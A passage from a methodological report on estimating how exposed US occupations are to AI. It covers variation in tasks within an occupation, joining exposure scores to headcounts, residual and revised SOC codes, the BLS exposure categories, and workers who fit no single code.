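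The way the index is built also matters, and probably makes the 0.05 too low. Two people in the same occupation can get different scores only if they rate 44 general activities differently, because the model assigns each activity the same exposure for both. These activities account for 46% of working hours in sales jobs but only 17% among machine operators, so the index misses most of what distinguishes one machine operator from another. The adverts describe much more specific tasks but are noisier, so 0.08 may be somewhat too high.

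The index has a correlation of −0.62 with the 2013 scores, so the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as most open to automation tend to be among the least exposed to LLMs today. The dispute over 47% and 9% is still a good lesson in method, but neither number is an estimate of exposure to current AI.

### Tasks recorded job by job in the United States

The closest American equivalent is the Occupational Requirements Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs so that the Social Security Administration can decide disability claims. According to *What Makes Work from Home Work?* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2025), an interviewer selects particular jobs at an employer, asks the main purpose of each job, and then asks which tasks the workers have to do. Because employers describe the job freely, the survey can pick up tasks missing from O\*NET's lists, but an employer who answers from memory may forget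 some.

The 2018–2022 round produced 555,081 distinct pairs of occupation and task. Nestoriak and Oh used a language model to match each one to the most similar of 18,396 O\*NET tasks, using occupation titles to favour tasks from similar occupations. Based on a check of 230 matches, they estimate that about 84% were reasonable. Only 40% of the matched tasks came from the same occupation's O\*NET list. Some of the other 60% are errors, and others arise because many tasks, such as answering customers' questions, appear under several occupations in slightly different words. Even so, a score built only from an occupation's own list will miss or misdescribe part of what employers say the job involves.

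The study is about remote work, not AI exposure, but it gives a good idea of how often one value fits a whole occupation. Of the 438 occupations with an estimate, 229 had almost no jobs that allowed telework, so a single "no" is right for nearly everyone in them. In other occupations, a single answer would be wrong for many workers. Telework was available in 65% of software developers' jobs and 24% of customer service representatives' jobs.

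Customer service jobs that allowed telework involved less communication with colleagues and less helping of others. Many exposure scores treat these interactive tasks as hard for AI, so two customer service jobs with the same occupation code could well have different exposure. The pattern was weaker across the economy. When Nestoriak and Oh compared jobs within every occupation at once, only one of the four kinds of interactive task they looked at, helping others, still had a clear link to telework.

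Nestoriak and Oh's poster, *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model*, points out that many studies of AI use by occupation ignore differences in tasks within an occupation, and proposes its data as a benchmark. The data would test US exposure scores better than anything now available, because the sample represents jobs across the country rather than one employer's vacancies. But the job records contain confidential information, so outside researchers cannot simply download them, and employers mostly answered before ChatGPT came out.

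### Checks for analysts who have only occupation scores

Most analysts will have an exposure score and a headcount for each occupation code but no data on individual workers. They can still find out which of their results are likely to depend on differences within occupations.

The quickest check is to replace each occupation's single score with a plausible spread of scores. If workers' exposure is roughly normally distributed around the occupation's score *S* with a standard deviation of σ, the share of workers above a cutoff *T* is the area under the standard normal curve above (*T* − *S*) ÷ σ. The table uses a cutoff of one half. The σ values of 0.05 and 0.08 are the British estimates. The value of 0.15 is deliberately wide because the 2023 rubric gives each task 0, 0.5 or 1, which spreads scores more than either British method.

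| Occupation's score | Share above half, σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.44 (bookkeeping clerks) | 12% | 23% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 73% | 63% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99% | 91% |

With a million clerks, the count of exposed workers rises from zero to between 120,000 and 340,000. For occupations that score 0.30 or 0.70, the usual method of counting everyone or no one as exposed is nearly right unless scores vary widely within the occupation. An analyst can add up these shares instead of whole occupations and publish the total for two or three values of σ. If the total barely changes across those values, finer data would probably not change it much either.

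O\*NET's own list gives a rough idea of σ. Suppose each worker does *m* of the *n* listed tasks, chosen at random, and spends equal time on each. Then:

σ² = (variance of the task scores ÷ *m*) × (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

The clerks have 28 tasks, whose scores have a variance of 0.07 under the illustrative labels. If each clerk does 20 of the tasks, σ is about 0.03, and if each does only five, it is about 0.11. Workers in the US survey by Bick and colleagues ticked fewer than five of the ten activities it listed, so the higher figure is plausible. Real clerks' tasks also aren't a random selection. Someone who runs payroll probably prepares the tax forms too, and if tasks that go together are similarly exposed, the true spread is larger than the formula gives.

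A claim that some workers are *entirely* exposed needs a different test, which uses O\*NET's relevance ratings. If 80% of the workers in an occupation do a task that AI cannot help with, at most 20% can have a fully exposed job. Core tasks are relevant to at least 67% of respondents, so if even one core task is unexposed, at most 33% of workers can be fully exposed. For the clerks, banking cash and checks is an unexposed core task. The 2013 score of 98%, applied to every clerk, would therefore fail this test if a reader took it as the share of clerks whose whole job a machine could do.

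The analyst can also estimate σ from a small sample of job adverts. If scores are roughly normal, thirty recent adverts for one occupation, from many different employers, are enough to estimate σ to within about 25% either way. The analyst should score them with the same rubric as the main estimate, because a different one would mix up differences between jobs with differences between methods. This work is most worthwhile for large occupations within about 0.1 of the cutoff, where an error would put the most people on the wrong side of it. If the adverts fall into two clear groups, such as accounts payable specialists and general account clerks, that is a reason to report two scores, since a single σ describes neither group well.

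The British team's check on its own survey is worth copying where there is some record of who uses AI. The survey's activities cover only part of working hours, so the researchers recalculated the index twice, treating all the remaining work first as unexposed and then as fully exposed. The unexposed version predicted workers' reported AI use about as well as the main index did, while the fully exposed version did little better than chance. An analyst with only occupation averages of AI use can run the same comparison across occupations, but it will not show whether the high scores within each occupation belong to the workers who use AI.

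## Attaching scores to headcounts

O\*NET does not record how many people work in each occupation, so researchers must get headcounts elsewhere. For its study of AI exposure, the Pew Research Center matched O\*NET's occupations to a household survey. Most US studies use the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers. The latest figures, from BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), cover 155,495,730 jobs in about 830 occupations in May 2025.

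OEWS excludes the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), which includes self-employment, counts 170.3 million jobs for 2025. A percentage calculated from OEWS therefore leaves out about 15 million jobs, including those of freelance bookkeepers.

The mix of jobs in OEWS is also older than its date suggests. The May 2025 figures combine six rounds of the survey, the earliest from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. BLS updates each employer's total employment from recent records, but a firm that answered in 2022 and has since halved its share of clerks can still contribute its old mix of occupations.

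### Several task lists under one code

SOC codes have six digits. O\*NET adds two more for its finer occupations, so one SOC code can have several task lists. For example, O\*NET has a separate list for acute care nurses, whom OEWS counts among 3.4 million registered nurses. No agency publishes the number of workers in each specialty, so researchers usually give the specialties equal weight, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* does. Registered nurses also have a general list that describes most of them, but equal weighting counts it no more than the acute care list.

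Suppose 100,000 workers share a code with two specialties. Specialty A scores 0.8 and specialty B scores 0.2, so the equally weighted score is 0.5. If nine in ten workers are in B, the true average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26. With *p* as the share of workers in A, the error is:

equal-weight score − true score = (score of A − score of B) × (½ − *p*)

The error here is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The error can't be more than half the gap between the two scores, so the split hardly matters when specialties have similar scores.

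A threshold count can be off by much more. Suppose everyone in a specialty has that specialty's score and the cutoff is one half.

| Method | Workers counted as exposed |
|---|---|
| Average the two scores equally | 100,000 |
| Divide the headcount equally between A and B | 50,000 |
| Average the scores using the true split | 0 |
| Count A and B separately using the true split | 10,000 |

As with any merged code, the count is right only if the analyst keeps the two scores apart.

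The problem affects a minority of codes. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* merges 911 O\*NET occupations into 786 six-digit codes. Each code that combines several occupations accounts for at least one of the 125 extra occupations, so at most 125 codes (16%) need averaging. An analyst can score each of these codes twice, once using its lowest-scoring specialty and once using its highest. If both scores fall on the same side of the cutoff, the way workers are split among the specialties doesn't affect the count. If they fall on opposite sides, a professional register or a sample of job adverts may provide a rough split.

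### Workers in "all other" codes

Most groups in the SOC end with an "all other" code for workers who fit none of the named occupations. Some of these codes cover many workers.

| Residual code | Jobs, May 2025 | Share of its group |
|---|---|---|
| Business operations specialists, all other | 1,087,090 | 14.5% of business operations specialists |
| Managers, all other | 622,190 | 5.6% of management occupations |
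| Computer occupations, all other | 435,370 | 9.0% of computer occupations |
| Engineers, all other | 154,070 | 8.6% of engineers |
| Financial specialists, all other | 132,130 | 4.3% of financial specialists |

These five codes hold 2.4 million jobs, or 1.6% of the OEWS total. The business operations code is larger than any named occupation in its group. The computing code has almost five times as many jobs as computer programmers (92,230), the occupation with the highest coverage in Massenkoff and McCrory's Claude data.

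A residual code has no task list because its workers do not share a set of tasks. O\*NET describes some specialties within these codes but not the other workers under them. Eloundou and colleagues include two of these specialties, online merchants and computer systems engineers, among the examples they print from the database.

Collab365 (2026), a commercial site that ranks US occupations by exposure, leaves out 47 "all other" occupations that have no official task list. It does score one large residual code, *Computer occupations, all other*, at 66 out of 100, with a range of 59 to 73. The score comes from 215 task statements, which presumably belong to the specialties that O\*NET describes. If those specialties covered only half the code's workers, and the rest could have any level of exposure, the code's true score could be anywhere from 33 to 83.

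Studies deal with residual codes in three main ways:

- They drop them, as Frey and Osborne did with 4.6 million jobs. If the analyst also removes those jobs from the total, the result assumes that residual workers are as exposed as everyone else on average. If the jobs stay in the total, they count as unexposed.
- They impute a score, which means predicting it from other information, such as the scores of occupations in the same major group. A prediction like this tends to be close to the group's average, so it will rarely identify a residual code as unusually exposed.
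- They borrow a score from the specialties that O\*NET describes or from neighboring codes. This works if the undescribed workers do similar work, which nobody has checked.

Dropping a residual code rather than including it makes little difference to an average. Suppose the named business operations occupations average 0.50 and the residual code's true score is 0.70. The group then averages 0.50 without the code and 0.53 with it. A threshold count includes either all of the code's 1,087,090 jobs or none of them, which moves the national figure by 0.7 percentage points. An analyst can show how much this matters by publishing the count twice, once with every imputed or missing code below the cutoff and once with all of them above it.

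Employers also have to use residual codes for jobs too new to have their own code. If AI is creating or changing many of those jobs, the residual codes lack task lists where those lists would matter most to an exposure estimate.

### Occupations lost at each join

Every join between two sources can lose occupations. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Siyi Yu reports how many occupations remain at each stage.

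| Requirement | Occupations left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Usable O\*NET ratings | 911 | |
| Merged into six-digit codes | 786 | 125 finer occupations became part of a shared code |
| Both AI exposure measures | 781 | 5 codes lacked one |
| A complete working-conditions score | 780 | Loan interviewers and clerks lacked ratings for hazards |
| A headcount from OEWS | 754 | 26 codes had no usable figure |
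| Wages, physical demands and job preparation | 736 | 18 codes lacked at least one |
| A matching title in the household survey | 244 | 510 of the 754 had no match with complete data |

Yu's main results use 754 of the 786 codes, dropping only 4%. Those 754 codes cover 129.6 million jobs, or 92.0% of national employment, so about 11 million jobs are missing. Some of those jobs are in codes that never had O\*NET ratings and so were not among the 786. The join therefore leaves some jobs without scores, as well as some scored codes without headcounts.

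One reason jobs drop out when scores are joined to headcounts is that OEWS sometimes publishes a single figure for two SOC codes. Home health aides and personal care aides have separate codes and separate O\*NET lists, but OEWS reports them together as the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs in May 2025. A researcher who joins the files on six-digit codes alone will lose all of those jobs. Averaging the two scores before the join keeps them, but again assumes that they are split equally between the two occupations.

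The loss can be smaller when researchers join datasets by task instead of by occupation. Yu searched the August 2026 O\*NET release for the wording of the tasks Anthropic had scored and found 98.8% of the 18,838 statements.

Old headcounts are a less visible problem. Yu combines the 2026 O\*NET ratings with OEWS employment data from May 2021, which covered about 141 million jobs, nearly 15 million fewer than in 2025. Yu finds that occupations with higher exposure score lower on dull, dirty and dangerous conditions. Weighting occupations by headcount instead of equally makes that association about a fifth weaker.

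### Matching scores to household surveys

OEWS data come from employers and cover jobs and wages, so they cannot show how exposure differs by age, sex or education. Researchers who need those breakdowns use household surveys such as the Current Population Survey, whose occupation codes are even coarser. When two SOC codes share one household survey code, as those for astronomers and physicists do, analysts can weight their scores by OEWS headcounts. They cannot do this for O\*NET's specialties because no headcounts exist for them.

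Merging also changes any measure that ranks occupations. Pew Research Center defines the most exposed occupations as the top 25% of a ranking, and that group changes when the ranking contains fewer, broader occupations. Pew therefore recalculated exposure after the match with the household survey instead of keeping the earlier labels.

An incomplete match can distort comparisons between groups. Yu linked occupations to the household survey only where their titles were identical, ignoring details such as punctuation and capitals. The 244 matches cover 72.1% of the jobs in the main sample, or about two-thirds of all jobs in OEWS. They include 76.5% of jobs in the group with better conditions and higher exposure, but 68.6% in the group with worse conditions and lower exposure. Women hold 56.1% of the matched jobs in the better-conditions group and 36.9% in the other, but including the unmatched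 occupations could widen or narrow that gap. Matching through the official list that links census codes to SOC codes should lose far fewer jobs than matching titles.

Household surveys also contain errors in occupation coding. Respondents describe their jobs in a few words, and a coder or a program assigns an occupation code. "I do the accounts for a building firm" could describe a bookkeeping clerk or an accountant.

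Suppose there are 1 million clerks and 1.4 million accountants, and the survey codes 10% of the clerks as accountants and 5% of the accountants as clerks. Then 170,000 people have the wrong code, but the count of accountants is only 30,000 too high, because it includes 100,000 clerks and leaves out 70,000 accountants. If accountants score above the cutoff for exposure and clerks score below it, the count of exposed workers is also 30,000 too high.

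The errors matter more when a researcher compares outcomes in the two occupations. About 7% of the people under each code actually work in the other occupation. If the true difference in AI use between clerks and accountants is 20 percentage points, the survey will show about 17. Random coding errors usually make exposed and unexposed occupations look more alike than they are, so a study may underestimate the effect of exposure on employment or pay. Errors also create false career moves when a survey codes the same person's job differently in different years.

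### When the codes change

The US government revises the SOC about once a decade. The White House Office of Management and Budget announced the current version in *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017), five years before ChatGPT. That revision gave project management specialists and data scientists their own codes, which held 1,066,670 and 262,440 jobs, respectively, in May 2025. Employers had previously reported such workers under other codes, including residual ones, so studies that dropped the residual codes also dropped some of these workers.

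Older exposure scores need a crosswalk to the new codes. Felten, Raj and Seamans published theirs under the 2010 codes, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* converts them with the official crosswalk. If several old codes feed into a new one, Yu averages their scores. Weighting the scores by old headcounts would be better than averaging them equally when whole old codes merge. It helps less when only part of an old code moves, because the crosswalk doesn't show how many workers moved with it.

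A different problem arises when an old code splits, because every new code inherits its score. Suppose an old code scored 0.5 because it combined work that would now score 0.8 with work that would score 0.2. After the split, both new codes have a score of 0.5. The finer classification adds no information about exposure unless a researcher scores the new task lists.

Revisions also break employment series. The 2018 codes put many designers of websites and apps under "web and digital interface designers" instead of "web developers". In May 2025 the designers' code had 113,330 jobs and the developers' code had 70,190. Anyone who tracked "web developers" across the change would see a steep fall in employment that had nothing to do with AI. Researchers usually fix this by adding the new codes back together for the whole period. This gives a consistent series, but it treats developers and designers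 as one occupation even in the years when the data separate them.

Another break is coming in 2028, when agencies are to start using a revised SOC. OMB asked for comments on the revision in *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024). According to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*, that notice proposed keeping the 2018 principles and major groups, and invited proposals for new detailed occupations. A second notice will contain the recommendations of the committee in charge, but the schedule lists its date as "TBD". The committee was still reviewing comments when BLS published its *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025) that September, and no second notice appears to have followed by early December 2026. The final structure is due in 2027.

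Headcounts will take longer to switch to the new codes, because each OEWS release combines three years of survey responses. If employers start reporting under the new codes in 2028, the May 2031 release will be the first in which all six survey rounds use them, unless BLS recodes the older responses. Until then, analysts will need crosswalks for at least part of the data.

### The official exposure categories

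In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories for all 831 occupations in its employment projections. Its method shows how a statistical agency handles missing scores, old codes and sources that disagree. BLS combined five existing measures and scored no tasks itself. Earlier sections described four of these measures. The fifth, by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply Eloundou and colleagues' framework.

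| Measure | Type | What it scores | Year of AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Theoretical | Abilities related to ten AI applications | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Theoretical | Tasks an LLM could speed up, rated by people and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and co-authors | Theoretical | Tasks an LLM could speed up, rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed | Claude use matched to tasks | 2025, with task ratings from 2023 |
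| Microsoft's *Working with AI* | Observed | Copilot use matched to work activities | Mostly 2024 |

BLS then took these steps:

1. Convert each measure to the codes used in the projections, which follow the 2018 SOC.
2. Replace each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score on that measure.
3. Predict any missing rank from the occupation's ranks on the other measures and its major group.
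4. Take the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two observed ranks.
5. Use a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their score. BLS ranked occupations on each version and used each occupation's median rank, which avoids having to choose how much credit to give tasks that need extra software.

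Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and observed ranks of 0.80 and 0.20. Its theoretical median is 0.85 and its observed median is 0.50. The median of two numbers is their average, so the 0.50 does not show that the Claude and Copilot data disagree strongly. Two of the three theoretical measures use nearly the same rubric. If they give similar ranks, one of them will usually be the median, and the ability-based measure will have little influence.

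Ranks put all five measures on the same scale, but they discard the distances between scores. This especially affects the Claude measure, because many occupations have no coverage. If 200 of the 831 occupations score zero, all 200 get a rank of 0, and the next occupation gets 0.24 even if its coverage is only 1%. Ranks also count occupations rather than workers, so an occupation's rank can change when BLS splits or merges other codes.

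Five measures for 831 occupations give 4,155 possible ranks. BLS had 3,944 and imputed the other 211, about 5%. The imputed ranks all belong to 75 occupations (9%), which lack an average of 2.8 of their five ranks. These occupations' categories may therefore depend more on imputed ranks than on observed ones. Many of the 75 are probably residual codes, since these have no task lists for the source studies to score. An analyst who uses the categories to decide who needs retraining should check whether an occupation is one of the 75.

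The categories are relative. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the very high group contains 206 of the 831 occupations, about a quarter. If every occupation's score doubled, the ranks would stay the same, so the number of jobs in the very high group cannot replace a threshold count.

BLS cautions that a language model's ratings vary with the model and the prompt, that all five measures treat the parts of an occupation's work as independent, and that the observed measures do not record the user's occupation. It adds that the theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, that the observed measures may overrepresent early adopters, and that most of the sources leave out image and video generation. Gaps in the sources, crosswalks and imputation can also affect an occupation's category.

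According to BLS, a low category does not mean that an occupation is safe from AI, and the categories do not distinguish between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high group, but the projections released the same day show customer service losing 141,800 jobs (5%) by 2035 and web developer jobs growing by nearly 4%.

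## Counting workers who do not fit one code

Official statistics give each job one occupation code, and an exposure estimate gives each code one score. That works for a person who does one kind of work for one employer, but less well for an office manager who also keeps the books, a nurse with a second job, a freelance translator, or anyone whose kind of work is newer than the list of codes. Statistical agencies have rules for all of these people, and the rules affect exposure estimates in different ways.

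### Jobs that combine two occupations

When one job fits several SOC codes, the worker belongs in the occupation "that requires the highest level of skill", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*. If the skill requirements do not measurably differ, the worker belongs in the occupation that takes up the most time. The Bureau's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives the example of someone who both manages sales and sells. If managing requires more skill than selling, that person counts as a sales manager, even if selling fills most of the week.

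Suppose a worker spends 60% of the time on work that scores 0.7 and 40% on work that scores 0.1, and both need about the same skill. The worker goes under the first occupation and gets its score of 0.7. The true score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.46, which is below the line of half exposed. In general:

score used − true score = (score of the coded occupation − score of the other) × share of time spent on the other

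In the example, the error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. When workers are coded to the occupation that takes the most time, the other occupation takes up at most half the week, so the error is at most half the gap between the scores. When they are coded to the occupation that needs the most skill, the error can be almost as large as the whole gap. If the occupation scoring 0.7 needs more skill but takes up only 20% of the week, the worker still gets 0.7, although the true score is 0.22.

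Coding by skill also prevents errors from cancelling out. Suppose 100 workers divide their time between these two occupations, and the share they spend in the occupation scored 0.7 is spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

| Method | Average exposure | Workers at half or more |
|---|---|---|
| Score each worker by actual time | 0.40 | 29 |
| Code by most time | 0.40 | 50 |
| Code by highest skill, if the 0.7 work needs more | 0.70 | 100 |
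| Code by highest skill, if the 0.1 work needs more | 0.10 | 0 |

Coding by time makes some workers' scores too high and others' too low, but the errors cancel out in the average. Coding by skill shifts all 100 workers' scores in the same direction. Across the whole economy, it probably overstates exposure, because average exposure on the 2023 scores rises with pay and better-paid occupations usually need more skill.

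The error is smaller if the task list for the higher-skilled occupation already includes the other work. O\*NET keeps any task that at least 25% of surveyed workers consider relevant, so if many sales managers sell, their task list and exposure score probably include selling. The error does not shrink in this way for workers who combine unusual types of work.

A separate rule for supervisors can push exposure scores down. In most service, sales, office and manual occupations, people get a supervisor's code only if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. Someone who spends 70% of their time supervising a production line and 30% working on it counts as a production worker. If supervising scored 0.4, because it involves schedules and reports, and production work scored 0.1, this person's true score would be 0.31, but the estimate would use 0.1.

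Household and business surveys can also code the same hybrid job differently. Coders for household surveys work from a few words and usually cannot ask follow-up questions, whereas coders for business surveys often can. A receptionist who also does the bookkeeping may therefore be coded as a receptionist in one source and a bookkeeping clerk in the other, depending on which duty she mentions.

There is little evidence on how common hybrid jobs are. Surveys that store one code per job cannot count them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says only that they are "likely common in smaller establishments". Nestoriak and Oh found that employers often describe tasks from outside an occupation's own O\*NET list, but this is only weak evidence that hybrid jobs are common. Andela, a company that supplies technology workers, found 1,582 job adverts that mixed skills from several established software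 and machine learning roles. An advert needed only two of those skills to qualify, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people do the combined job.

AI may be causing more jobs to combine tasks from different occupations. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* cites OpenAI research that found workers using ChatGPT for tasks outside the usual boundaries of their occupations. The ChatGPT records show what people asked for help with, and a few requests of this kind do not put a worker in a different occupation.

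Without a count of hybrid workers, an analyst can only test assumed values for their share of the workforce. If 10% of workers had hybrid jobs and each scored 0.24 too high, the national average would be 2.4 percentage points too high. A count of workers above an exposure threshold could be further off. If all the hybrid workers resembled the 100 in the table and the work scored 0.7 needed more skill, the count would wrongly include 71% of them, or about 7% of the workforce. That is a severe case, because people often combine occupations with similar scores, such as bookkeeping and payroll.

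### People with more than one job

In November 2026, 9.0 million Americans, or 5.5% of employed people, held more than one job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected demographic and economic characteristics*. The share was 5.8% a year earlier. Of these workers, 5.2 million had a full-time main job and a part-time second one, 2.2 million had two part-time jobs, and 375,000 had two full-time jobs.

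The Current Population Survey, which interviews households, counts each of these people once. The government's monthly payroll survey counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls appears twice (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). OEWS, the employer survey behind most exposure estimates, also counts jobs. The table shows how four people who all do bookkeeping are counted.

| Person | Household survey | Employer survey |
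|---|---|---|
| Works for two firms | Counted once | Counted twice |
| Works for one firm and freelances in the evenings | Counted once | Counted once |
| Only freelances, with no company | Counted once | Missing |
| Only freelances, through her own company | Counted once | Counted once, if she is on its payroll |

Suppose someone works 30 hours a week as a bookkeeping clerk, with an exposure score of 0.44, and 10 hours as a dishwasher, with a score of zero. Weighted by hours, 33% of this person's work is exposed. An analyst who uses only the main job gets 44%. An employer survey counts the two jobs equally, which gives an average of 22%.

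To measure the exposure of people rather than jobs, an analyst can take the codes for both jobs from the household survey and average their scores, weighted by hours. This barely changes the national average. If 5.5% of workers spend a quarter of their hours in a second job that scores 0.3 lower than their main one, ignoring second jobs makes the average about 0.004 too high.

Multiple jobholding is more common among employed women (6.4%) than men (4.7%), and it reaches 8.2% among women aged 20 to 24. Exposure scores based on the main job therefore misdescribe young women's work more often than that of most other groups. The second job may also be the one a person expects to fall back on, which matters for retraining programs.

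### The self-employed

Employer surveys miss most people who work for themselves. In August 2025, the United States had 9.3 million unincorporated self-employed workers outside agriculture and 0.7 million in agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by class of worker and part-time status*. Together they made up about 6% of employed people.

Official tables count self-employed people who have incorporated their businesses as wage and salary workers. There were 7.0 million of them in February 2026, according to *Employment Level* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The matching FRED series for unincorporated self-employed workers outside agriculture was 8.7 million that month. Together, the two groups make up about a tenth of all employed people. Two freelance translators who do identical work can therefore be counted differently,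 because only the one who has set up a company can appear on a payroll.

The estimate also depends on the month chosen. The number of unincorporated self-employed workers outside agriculture fell from 9.5 million in November 2025 to 8.7 million in February 2026. FRED's series is not seasonally adjusted, so part of the fall may be the usual winter dip. An annual average is a safer basis for an estimate.

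Leaving these workers out of a national average causes an error of:

share of workers left out × (average score of those included − average score of those left out)

If the missing 6% score 0.15 lower than everyone else, the published average is 0.009 too high. The direction of the error is hard to guess because the self-employed include writers and translators, whose work is highly exposed, as well as builders and cleaners, whose work is not. The problem is more serious in occupations with many freelancers. If 40% of an occupation's workers are self-employed, a threshold count based on an employer survey omits 40% of the people it should include from that occupation. The bureau's employment projections include the self-employed and are a better source of headcounts for such occupations.

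Separating contractors from employees is even harder. Mary Beech of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) that the household survey's earnings data do not distinguish the two, although an occasional supplement does. Tax filings record payments to contractors but take a year or more to reach researchers.

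Brookings' *Employment records the missing piece in the US labor market* counts more than 18 million independent contractors, on-call workers, and people employed through temporary-help and contract firms, whose work it describes as often invisible in standard data. Adding that figure to the self-employed totals would double-count many independent contractors. The figure also overstates the gap in the data for exposure estimates, because an employer survey can record temporary workers' occupations through the agency that has them on its payroll, though not the businesses where they work.

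### Work too new or too rare for a code

To get an SOC code, a new occupation must involve work sufficiently different from that of existing occupations. The Census Bureau or the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the two agencies that count the whole workforce, must also have a survey that can identify its workers. The committee that revises the codes prefers new codes that link easily to old ones, to keep statistics comparable over time.

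An occupation does not need a minimum number of workers to get its own code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that surveys may detect a small occupation concentrated in one industry or region but miss a larger one spread across the economy. Occupations made up mostly of self-employed people are harder to identify because only household surveys cover those workers, and brief answers about their duties may not distinguish one specialty from another.

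The requirement for data is partly circular. Issues in Science and Technology's *Retooling the Definition of the Skilled Technical Workforce* points out that an occupation must be in the SOC before the two agencies collect and report data on it. People proposing a new code therefore have to provide other evidence, such as job titles in use, the industries that employ the workers, estimates of their number, and any licenses or training programs. The committee does not consider how many people support a proposal.

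New kinds of work can wait years for an occupation code. The government issued the first SOC in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. The next revision takes effect in 2028, and later ones are due every ten years. The 2018 revision added a net total of only 27 detailed occupations. Work that emerged in 2019 will have waited nine years for a code if the 2028 list includes it, and work that emerges in 2029 will probably wait until 2038. OEWS then needs another three years to replace the old codes in its headcounts, and Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* warns that the survey is not reliable for tracking change over time.

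Biomechatronics technicians, who maintain and repair the automated equipment that produces biological medicines, do not fit neatly into one occupation code. Their work requires knowledge of both the machines and the manufacturing process. According to Brookings, official data would put them among industrial machinery mechanics, mechanical engineers or bioengineers. A mechanic's hands-on tasks are likely to score much lower for AI exposure than an engineer's design and analysis. Most of the job adverts that Brookings examined asked for no more than a high school diploma, so the mechanics' code looks the closest. However, an employer who focuses on the specialized process knowledge might choose another code.

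Brookings used online worker profiles and job adverts compiled by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, to estimate how many people maintain machines in pharmaceutical manufacturing. The estimate rose from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. It is a proxy, and some of those workers may be ordinary mechanics. The growth could also be exaggerated, because far more people have an online profile now than in 2008. Even 57,000 workers would be under 0.04% of the jobs in OEWS. Giving all of them the wrong exposure score would not visibly change a national estimate, but it would mislead the technicians and the colleges that train them.

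David Autor, an economist at MIT, and three co-authors compared the job titles people wrote on census forms with the date each title first appeared. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers had jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of their 2026 paper.

The classification added most of those jobs long ago. "Mental health aide" was a new title in 1970, and "conference planner" was new in 1990. But the 18% gives a rough idea of how much new work appears between revisions. If that share built up evenly over about 47 years, roughly 4% of workers, or about 6 million people, would be in jobs introduced in the ten years before a new list takes effect. Many of them will fit an existing code well enough, so the number with a misleading score should be lower.

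Workers under 30 are the most likely to have jobs in new work, and workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have them than high school graduates. The largest share of recent new work is in professional and managerial occupations, which tend to have high exposure scores. If new duties in these occupations differ in exposure from the older ones, the error in exposure estimates will be concentrated among young graduates, whom many studies of AI and employment examine most closely.

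New work also pays more than similar existing work because few people have the skills for it, and the premium fades as others learn them. The premium is four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work. Missing codes would therefore affect an estimate of exposed pay more than an estimate of exposed jobs.

### Data workers who train AI

Data workers label examples, rate the answers of AI systems and check their output for harmful material. The exposure data built on O\*NET contain "no discrete categories for data workers", according to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026). Cohere is an AI company that depends on this kind of work.

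The best description of these workers comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America wrote with the advocacy group TechEquity, using a survey of 160 people and 15 interviews in the United States. It reports that technology companies usually reach these workers through layers of contractors. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The union campaigns on these workers' behalf, and 160 responses cannot show how many data workers there are.

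Official statistics can't provide a count of people who rate or review the output of AI and search systems. A person who rates search results for a contractor might be coded under data entry or an "all other" occupation. A lawyer who reviews AI-written contracts might be coded as a lawyer, because a job that spans occupations is assigned to the one requiring the most skill. OEWS would miss independent contractors, and household surveys would mostly count people who rate answers in the evenings under their other job.

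Their exposure is also uncertain. AI can already do some rating and labeling, which suggests a high score. But companies pay people for this work partly to catch AI's mistakes, and that part may be hard to automate. Among the surveyed workers, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These fears about the future don't measure exposure, and testing them would require a task list for data work. The list should include the hours spent waiting, since an estimate based only on paid tasks would overstate how much of the working week AI could speed up.

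### Why agencies do not simply add more codes

Finer codes leave fewer survey respondents in each occupation. The Current Population Survey samples about 60,000 households a month. If these contain about 70,000 workers, each sampled worker represents roughly 2,300 of the country's 163.6 million employed people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally uses a 90% confidence level, so the margin of error is 1.6 standard errors. For a simple random sample with *n* respondents in an occupation, that is about 1.6 ÷ √*n* of the estimated headcount.

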